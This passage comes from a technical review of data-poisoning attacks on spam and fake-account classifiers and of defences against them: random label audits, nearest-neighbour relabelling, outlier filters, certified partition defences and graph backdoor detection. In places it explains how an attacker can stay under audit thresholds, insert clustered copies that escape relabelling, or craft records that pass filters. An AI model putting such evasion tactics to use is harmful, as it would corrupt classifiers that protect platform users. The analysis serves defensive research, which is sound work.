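White-box access is more plausible for an academic detector. If its developers publish their code and train it on a public dataset, anyone can reproduce the model and search for the most damaging records, but getting those records into the dataset is difficult. ZhuBaJie's administrators, by contrast, could add false labels but might not know who was collecting the labels or which learner the collectors would train.

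### Attempts on deployed systems

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, which learns from users marking emails as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, a survey based on his experience fighting abuse at Google, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge numbers of spam emails this way. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

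This is close to the threat model. The spammers used a feedback button open to any user, and they tried to raise false negatives by marking spam as legitimate. But Bursztein does not say how many messages they marked, how many of the false labels entered training, or whether the filter let more spam through afterwards. His account is good evidence that attackers consider the method worth trying, but it is not evidence that the method works.

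False feedback against genuine content is also common, but much of it does not involve training data. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein includes this among his examples of data poisoning, but the ratings could hurt the app without any classifier learning from them, because stores display ratings and use them to rank apps.

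False reports against accounts can work in the same direct way. If a thousand people report a journalist's account and the platform suspends it automatically, the journalist has suffered a false positive, but the classifier has not changed. The attack becomes poisoning only if the suspension or the reports later serve as training labels. Both could happen at Facebook, where user reports and the results of enforcement rules feed the first stage of training.

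The false label could then last until the journalist wins an appeal and the reviewer's decision gives the platform a correct one. If the journalist gives up and opens a new account, the old one may remain in the training data as abusive. A campaign could therefore leave more false labels if it targets people who are unlikely to appeal.

Bursztein also describes attackers who buy fake likes for other people's content, either to get its owners punished or to hide which content they are promoting. A platform that treats bought likes as proof of guilt would mislabel those owners even if nobody filed a false report. He also mentions black-market posts about using Google to remove a competitor, which suggests that some attackers have a financial reason to cause false positives.

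Bursztein reports attempts to poison an email filter, and Xu and colleagues discuss poisoning as something an adversary might try. Neither source describes a deployed fake-account classifier that made errors because of poisoned records.

The lack of public reports of poisoning is weak evidence of safety. A platform may mistake poisoning for ordinary variation in its error rates, or see no change if the attacker has also corrupted the test labels. A platform that discovers an attack has reasons to keep it private, because disclosure would embarrass the company and reveal to other attackers which source of labels is vulnerable. Attackers have even less reason to publicise a method that still works.

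The lack of reported cases could also mean that few operators try poisoning. They can often change how their fake accounts behave, buy older accounts or replace the ones the platform removes. These methods work quickly and don't require knowing when the classifier will next be retrained. Poisoning makes most sense for an operator who expects to face the same classifier for a long time and can supply many labels with little effort, as Gmail's spammers could.

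## Finding and repairing poisoned records

The threat model assumes that a defender notices poisoning once it exceeds some share of the training records. That share depends on how the defender looks for poisoning. The most basic method is to have a person check the labels of randomly chosen records.

### What a random audit can find

If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen records all have correct labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. When 5% of the labels are wrong, checking 59 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same chance requires 299 records when 1% are wrong and 2,995 when 0.1% are wrong, or about 3/p in each case. The size of the training set hardly affects this number, so checking 299 records works about as well for a set of 100 million as for a set of 100,000.

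An attacker who expects an audit of 299 records and will accept an even chance of discovery can poison at most about 0.23% of the training set, or 23 records in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes and that the attacker's labels are the only wrong ones. Xu and colleagues report that 5–10% of the approximate labels in Facebook's first training stage were wrong. At 5%, an audit of 59 records will nearly always find a wrong label, whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. The defender therefore has to test whether there are more wrong labels than usual, which takes a larger sample. In the last two rows of the table, the audit has a 95% chance of detecting the increase and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

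| Usual share of wrong labels | Share after poisoning | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 59 |
| 0% | 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 10% | about 290 |
| 5% | 6% | about 5,600 |

Those two rows also assume that the defender knows the usual rate exactly. If that rate drifts between 5% and 10% from month to month, the defender can't distinguish one extra percentage point of poisoning from ordinary drift, however many records the audit covers.

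Concentrated attacks are easier to find if the defender divides the accounts into groups first. Suppose 10,000 records fall into 50 groups of 200, and an attacker flips 100 labels in one group, such as football fans. The overall share of wrong labels rises only from 5% to about 6%. But a defender who checks 20 records from each group, 1,000 in all, would find about 10 wrong labels among the football fans and about 1 in each of the other groups. This works only if the defender's groups roughly match the attacker's target.

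An audit of labels misses poisoned records whose labels are correct, such as real spam to which an attacker has added a brand name. It also corrects very few false labels. If 100 of 10,000 labels are false, checking 299 labels will correct about 3 false ones.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Kantartopoulos and colleagues use an automatic method both to detect poisoning and to repair it:

1. For each training record, find the five records with the most similar features.
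2. Find the most common label among these five neighbours.
3. If more than 60% of the neighbours have that label, and the record has a different one, count the record as poisoned.
4. Use the count to decide what share of the records to relabel.

Three neighbours out of five is exactly 60%, so at least four must disagree with a record's label before the method counts it.

The method works well when similar accounts belong to the same class and the attacker picks records at random. Suppose that all the accounts in one region of the data are fake, and the attacker has relabelled 7% of them as genuine. Each neighbour of a relabelled record has a 93% chance of still carrying the correct label. The chance that at least four of the five do is

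0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.93⁴ × 0.07 ≈ 96%

The method would therefore catch about 96% of the false labels, and would wrongly count only about one correct record in 9,000.

If the search counts a poisoned record as one of its own five neighbours, that neighbour always has the false label, so the record is caught only if the other four all have a different label. The share caught then falls to 0.93⁴, or 75%. Kantartopoulos and colleagues' pseudocode does not exclude the record from its own neighbours.

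Relabelling does much worse where the classes overlap. In the group of 100 accounts resembling lena_0417, 60 are fake. If each record's neighbours were a random draw from this group, the method would count 34% of the genuine accounts and 9% of the fakes as poisoned, even before any attack. Relabelling them would make about 19 correct labels wrong.

An attacker who relabels 11 of the fakes as genuine can make the ideal rule classify the whole group as genuine. The method would catch only about 2 of those 11 flips. It would also relabel some correctly labelled fakes as genuine, so about 48 accounts would end up labelled fake, slightly worse than the 49 the attacker left. The most efficient flips for an attacker are therefore among the hardest to repair this way.

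The method can also miss inserted records that resemble one another. If an operator inserts 50 near-identical copies of lena_0417 labelled "genuine", each copy's nearest neighbours are other copies with the same false label. The method would leave all 50 labels unchanged and might relabel the original record as genuine.

### How well the repair worked on tweets

Kantartopoulos and colleagues tested the repair after each of their four attacks.

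| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after repair | Records relabelled in the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, whole dataset | 48% | 81% | 10% |
| Insertion, whole dataset | 38% | 88% | 10% |
| Relabelling, average of 12 frames | 44% | 71% | 9% |
| Insertion, average of 12 frames | 67% | 77% | 16% |

On the whole dataset, the repair restored accuracy to its original 81% or better. Across the frames it recovered only part of the loss, and it lowered accuracy in four of the insertion frames: from 63% to 44% in frame 2, from 87% to 82% in frame 4, from 83% to 31% in frame 5, and from 47% to 30% in frame 9. Kantartopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the failures in frames 2, 5 and 9 and suggest that a different method or different settings might suit unbalanced data better.

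The repair also changed far more labels than the attacker had. In six of the relabelling frames, the attack had altered 1% of the records and the repair relabelled 8% or 10%, so the attacker had not touched at least seven-eighths of the labels the repair changed. Accuracy still rose in all six frames, by 15 to 59 points.

One possible explanation is that the repair mainly pushed the classifier back towards its earlier behaviour, rather than finding the false labels. Kantartopoulos and colleagues describe the repair as changing non-fake labels to fake, the reverse of both attacks. If the clean classifier classified nearly every record as fake, as its published figures suggest it may have, then changing more labels to fake would restore that behaviour whichever records were changed. A defender who did not know the direction of the attack could not rely on this.

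The reported figures for the insertion result on the whole dataset are also inconsistent. The repaired classifier's accuracy is given as 88%, but if it caught every malicious record and had 2% false positives, as reported, its accuracy would be at least 98%.

The data may have made the repair easier than it would be on a real platform. With about 1,000 tweets per account, many of a tweet's nearest neighbours are probably other tweets by the same account, so a vote among them would recover that account's original label. A platform that stores one record per account would have to rely on neighbours from other accounts.

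### Repairing labels that an attacker chose

Random flips are an easy test for a repair method. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, tested nearest-neighbour relabelling against a harder attack, in which the attacker retrains the classifier for every candidate flip and keeps the most damaging one. Their method compares each record with its nearest neighbours, not counting the record itself, and relabels it if at least half of them share a different label. The defender chooses the number of neighbours by testing several values on a small set of trusted records.

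The experiments used linear classifiers with 100 training records each, on breast-cancer data, handwritten digits and spam. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its clean level on the cancer and spam data and rose very slightly on the digits. On clean data, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse because it changed some correct labels.

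Paudice and colleagues expected this success because an attacker who wants to shift a linear boundary tends to flip the labels of records far from it. Such a record stands out because it sits among many correctly labelled ones. Their attacker did not account for the defence. An attacker who did could flip labels in mixed regions, or across whole clusters, and accept somewhat less damage per flip. Paudice and colleagues left attackers who try to avoid detection, or whose records support one another, for later work.

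The best number of neighbours also depends on how many labels are false. Larger numbers worked better when many were false, and smaller numbers worked better when few or none were. A defender has to choose the number before knowing how many labels are false.

### Filtering out suspicious records

Price used a filter to remove suspicious records instead of relabelling them. The filter measures each account's Mahalanobis distance from the average account on the two features that best identify the kind of bot being detected, such as likes and posts for spambots. This distance accounts for how widely each feature varies and how closely the two are related. The filter then discards the 20% of records farthest from the average.

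The filter discards a fifth of the data even if nobody has poisoned it. For the fake-follower detector, that would be about 1,365 of 6,825 accounts. Price plots accuracy with and without the filter but doesn't report how much the filter reduces accuracy on clean data. The loss probably falls unevenly, because accounts far from the average in likes and posts are the most active ones, and many of them may be genuine.

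This filter seems unlikely to stop the attack that adds mislabelled copies. The distance depends on an account's features, not its label, so a copy is exactly as far from the average as its original. The filter should therefore remove originals and copies at the same rate. If the copies were 16.7% of the data before filtering, they would be about 16.7% afterwards.

Price reports that the filter drastically reduced the damage from the attack that gives bots more likes, and that the detectors even seemed to identify spambots better than before the poisoning. A filter has more evidence to use against this attack, because the attack changes a feature that the filter measures. But if the filter also removed test accounts, the improvement may have come partly from losing the ones that were hardest to classify.

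Price adapted the idea from an earlier filter by Paudice and colleagues, which learns what normal records look like from a small trusted set. Price's version instead calculates the average from data that may already contain poison. Paudice and colleagues write that even their filter is of limited use against label flipping.

Another approach is to test each record's effect on the classifier before accepting it. Paudice and colleagues describe a method that measures how each record changes performance and discards the records that reduce it. This targets the damage directly but requires a lot of retraining. Kantartopoulos and colleagues' classifier took about ten minutes to train on three million tweets, so retraining it once for each tweet would take about 57 years. Methods that estimate a record's effect without retraining scale better.

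A more basic weakness of testing records one at a time is that poisoned records may be harmless alone. In the group with 60 fakes out of 100, the first nine flips leave a majority labelled fake, so the ideal rule does not change. A defender who tested each flip separately would accept all nine, and after a few more the classifier would pass the whole group as genuine. Suciu and colleagues' StingRay attack exploits this weakness.

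A platform could test batches instead, such as all the labels from one group of reporters. A batch's effect is easier to measure than a single record's, and there are far fewer batches to test. The platform would still need a trusted test set, because a poisoned one could make harmful batches look helpful.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

A filter that stops existing attacks may fail against an attack designed to evade it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this with five automatic filters. Each discarded the most unusual 5% of records in each class, but the filters used different measures of unusualness. One used a record's distance from the average of its class, for example, while others used its distance from its nearest neighbours or how badly a model fitted it.

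None of the earlier attacks tested could get past these filters, but the study's own attacks did. With insertions equal to 3% of the training set, they raised a linear support vector machine's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews with the filters in place. In experiments without defenses, Suya, Zhang and colleagues raised the error on Enron emails by more than 30 percentage points with insertions of the same size. The filters may therefore have prevented some of the harm, although the two studies used different attacks.

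The attacks work because a filter judges each record by comparing it with the rest of the data, and the attacker supplies part of that data. Records that lie close together make one another look normal. The attacker can also restrict the search to records that a given filter would accept. Koh and colleagues found that discarding records the trained model fits badly can also fail, because a model trained on the poison can fit it well.

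Their attacker knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set, which few outsiders would. The filters also ran without human review, which might have caught supposed emails that were meaningless jumbles of words. Still, a filter's success against random flips is weak evidence that it would work against someone who had studied it. Neither of the defences tested on Twitter data faced such an attacker.

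### Guarantees from a divided training set

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a particular prediction. The proof covers every possible attack within the budget, including those that nobody has yet invented. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by dividing up the training data:

1. Sort the training records into k separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself.
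2. Train one model on each part.
3. Classify each new account by a vote of the k models.

Inserting or deleting a record changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 50 models classify an account, and 40 vote fake and 10 vote genuine. Changing 14 votes could reduce the margin to 26 to 24, and the account would still count as fake. Changing a fifteenth could produce a tie. The prediction is therefore certified against up to 14 insertions or deletions. It is certified against only 7 label flips, because the sorting rule also uses the label, so a flip may move a record from one part to another and affect two votes.

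An ordinary random forest also takes a vote, but it gives no such guarantee because its trees learn from overlapping samples. With the usual sampling method, each record appears in about 63% of the samples, so one inserted record could affect about 63 of 100 trees. If each tree instead learned from its own separate part of the data, and 83 of the 100 classified lena_0417 as fake, an attacker could not make the account pass at a threshold of 0.5 by inserting 32 records.

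Lowering the threshold makes it harder for an attacker to hide a fake account but easier to get a genuine one flagged. Suppose 20 of the 100 separate trees classify a genuine account as fake. At a threshold of 0.5, the account is guaranteed not to be flagged after up to 30 insertions. At 0.3, the guarantee covers only 10 insertions.

The method's drawback is that each model is trained on little data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. Its last column gives the number of changes that the certificates cover for at least half of the test images.

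| Training data | What the attacker can do | Models | Records per model | Clean accuracy | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | Insert or delete | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | Insert or delete | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | Insert or delete | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | Insert or delete | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | Flip labels only | 1,000 | 50 labels | 89.0% | 392 |

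On the digits, the certificates cover changes to almost 1% of the training set with a fairly small loss of accuracy. On the photographs, they cover only 9 changes in 50,000, or 0.018%. Using more models made that result worse, because each model was then trained on only 200 photographs and made so many mistakes that the votes were close.

Certificates are much stronger when the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from the features of all the records while using only the labels in its own part. The sorting rule can ignore labels, so flipping a label can change only one model's vote instead of two. This version applies to an attacker who files false reports about existing accounts, but not to an operator who creates accounts, because then the features can't be trusted either.

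Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole budget separately against each test image. An indiscriminate attacker has to use one poisoned training set against all accounts, so the real damage could be smaller than the certificates allow but never larger. Certificates therefore provide an upper limit on the security evaluation curve, which experiments with attacks cannot do. The limit applies only to the test records, so it doesn't cover kinds of accounts that the test set lacks.

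With k models, a certificate can cover at most about k/2 changes. An operator with 10,000 undetected fakes might get about 1,300 of them into Facebook's first-stage training set, so covering them would take at least 2,600 models. That set has about 292 million records, so each model would have more than 110,000 to learn from. Large platforms can therefore divide their data more easily than academic developers can, though running thousands of models on every account would take a lot of computation.

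There may be little room for a fundamentally better method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true, dividing the data this way comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples. Improvements within that factor are still worthwhile. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reports larger certificates from cutting the data into smaller parts and using each part in several models. Other methods train models on independent random samples, but their guarantees hold only with high probability, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

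### Certificates from random labels, and for trees

Another kind of certificate comes from deliberately adding noise to the training labels. Levine and Feizi describe a method by Rosenfeld and colleagues that is equivalent to training many models, flipping each training label with a fixed probability before each run, and taking the majority prediction. A few flips by an attacker then have little effect because the labels are already so noisy.

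In a simple version of the argument, each label has a 40% chance of being randomly flipped. If an attacker flips one record's label, any particular noisy label for that record becomes at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely as before. If 20% of the models vote genuine, one flip by the attacker can therefore raise that share to at most 30%, and two can raise it to at most 45%, so two flips cannot change the majority vote. A more careful calculation can certify that the vote withstands more flips.

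Training thousands of models this way would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, whose average result they could calculate directly. But the noise lowers accuracy. On the ten handwritten digits, their method had less than 60% clean accuracy, and its certificates covered fewer than 200 flips for a typical image. Levine and Feizi's label-only method reached 93.9% accuracy with certificates for 645 flips.

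Decision trees need a different argument, because a few changed records can alter which questions the tree uses. Suppose a tree has only one question, and the learner picks the one with the fewest training mistakes. Each flip changes any question's mistakes by at most one, so it narrows the gap between two questions by at most two. If the best question makes 1,000 mistakes and the runner-up makes 1,400, 199 flips cannot change the choice. Suppose the chosen question puts an account in a group with 60 fake and 40 genuine training accounts. Nine flips cannot change the question or overturn that majority, so the account's classification has a certificate for 9 flips.

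Real trees are harder to certify. The runner-up is often nearly the same question, such as a threshold of 10.1 instead of 10, and may make only one more mistake than the chosen question. The simple argument then gives no guarantee, even though switching thresholds would affect hardly any accounts. A useful certificate has to cover every tree that the poisoned data might produce and show that they all classify the account the same way. The number of possible trees grows quickly with each level of questions.

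### Defences for graph models

Certificates from a divided training set hold only if adding or changing one record leaves the others unchanged. In a detector that uses connections between accounts, one new account that befriends 1,000 people can change the features of 1,000 other records. Those records may be spread across all the parts, so a single insertion could change every vote.

The effect of a false label can also spread through the connections between accounts. A graph neural network often trains with labels for only a small share of the accounts, so one false label can affect the predictions for many unlabelled neighbours. Few defences address this. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) point out in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* that most work on attacks against graph models concerns changes to the connections.

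Their own defence, CoLAT, uses two models. One learns to detect labels that do not fit the surrounding network, on the assumption that connected items usually belong to the same class. The other is the classifier. CoLAT changes each of the most suspicious labels to the alternative that the classifier fits worst, trains the classifier on the altered labels, and repeats the cycle. Some changes happen to restore the correct label, while the others train the classifier not to depend too heavily on any few labels.

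The table shows accuracy on Cora ML, a network of research papers linked by citations, under one of the attacks they tested.

| Labels the attacker flipped | No defence | With CoLAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 78.8% |
| 20% | 49.3% | 74.7% |
| 30% | 35.6% | 67.4% |

CoLAT helped less against a second attack at the highest level, where it raised accuracy from 46% to 53%. It also helped less on a much larger citation network. When the first attack flipped 30% of the labels there, accuracy was 25% with the defence and 21% without it.

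Cleaning the data is not the main reason CoLAT works. In one run with 28 false labels, it restored 10, changed 7 to a different wrong class, and flipped 13 correct labels. The training set ended up with 31 wrong labels, three more than before, but accuracy was 12 points higher. When Bissessur and colleagues used the first model only to correct suspicious labels once before training, most of the benefit disappeared. With 20% of labels flipped, this one-off correction added about 1 point under one attack and 8 under the other, compared with 13 and 26 for the full method. Nearest-neighbour relabelling also corrects labels only once, so it may have similar limits on networks.

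The assumption that neighbours share a class is a problem for fake accounts. Citations usually link papers on the same subject, but bots follow real people and try to get followed back, and an operator can add such links deliberately. On a network of actors where neighbours often differ in class, CoLAT gained only about 4 points under the stronger attack and nothing under the weaker one. Bissessur and colleagues did not test CoLAT on fake accounts. They also used attacks from earlier work, so an attacker who adapted to CoLAT might do better.

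Defences against backdoors in graph models have faced attackers who adapt to them. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAETORIAN, a defence that looks for small groups of added nodes that act as a trigger. To change a prediction, such a group must strongly influence its target. It can do so with many nodes, which then resemble one another unusually closely, or with a few nodes that each have an outsized effect. PRAETORIAN checks for both signs, removes suspicious nodes, and trains the classifier not to respond to them.

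Across four networks, 98.5% of the nodes that the PRAETORIAN defence flagged as attacked were under attack, and it found 94.6% of all attacked nodes. With the defence in place, the backdoors worked only 0.55% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell by 0.62 points. Attackers who adapted to the defence could raise their success rate to 80% or more only by adding so many nodes that clean accuracy fell by over 10 points. If they kept clean accuracy high, they succeeded at most 18.1% of the time.

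That trade-off deters someone who wants a hidden backdoor, because the fall in accuracy would reveal the attack. It would deter the attacker in this threat model less, because lower accuracy is part of the aim. The drawback for this attacker is that adding more nodes uses up the modification budget and makes discovery more likely.
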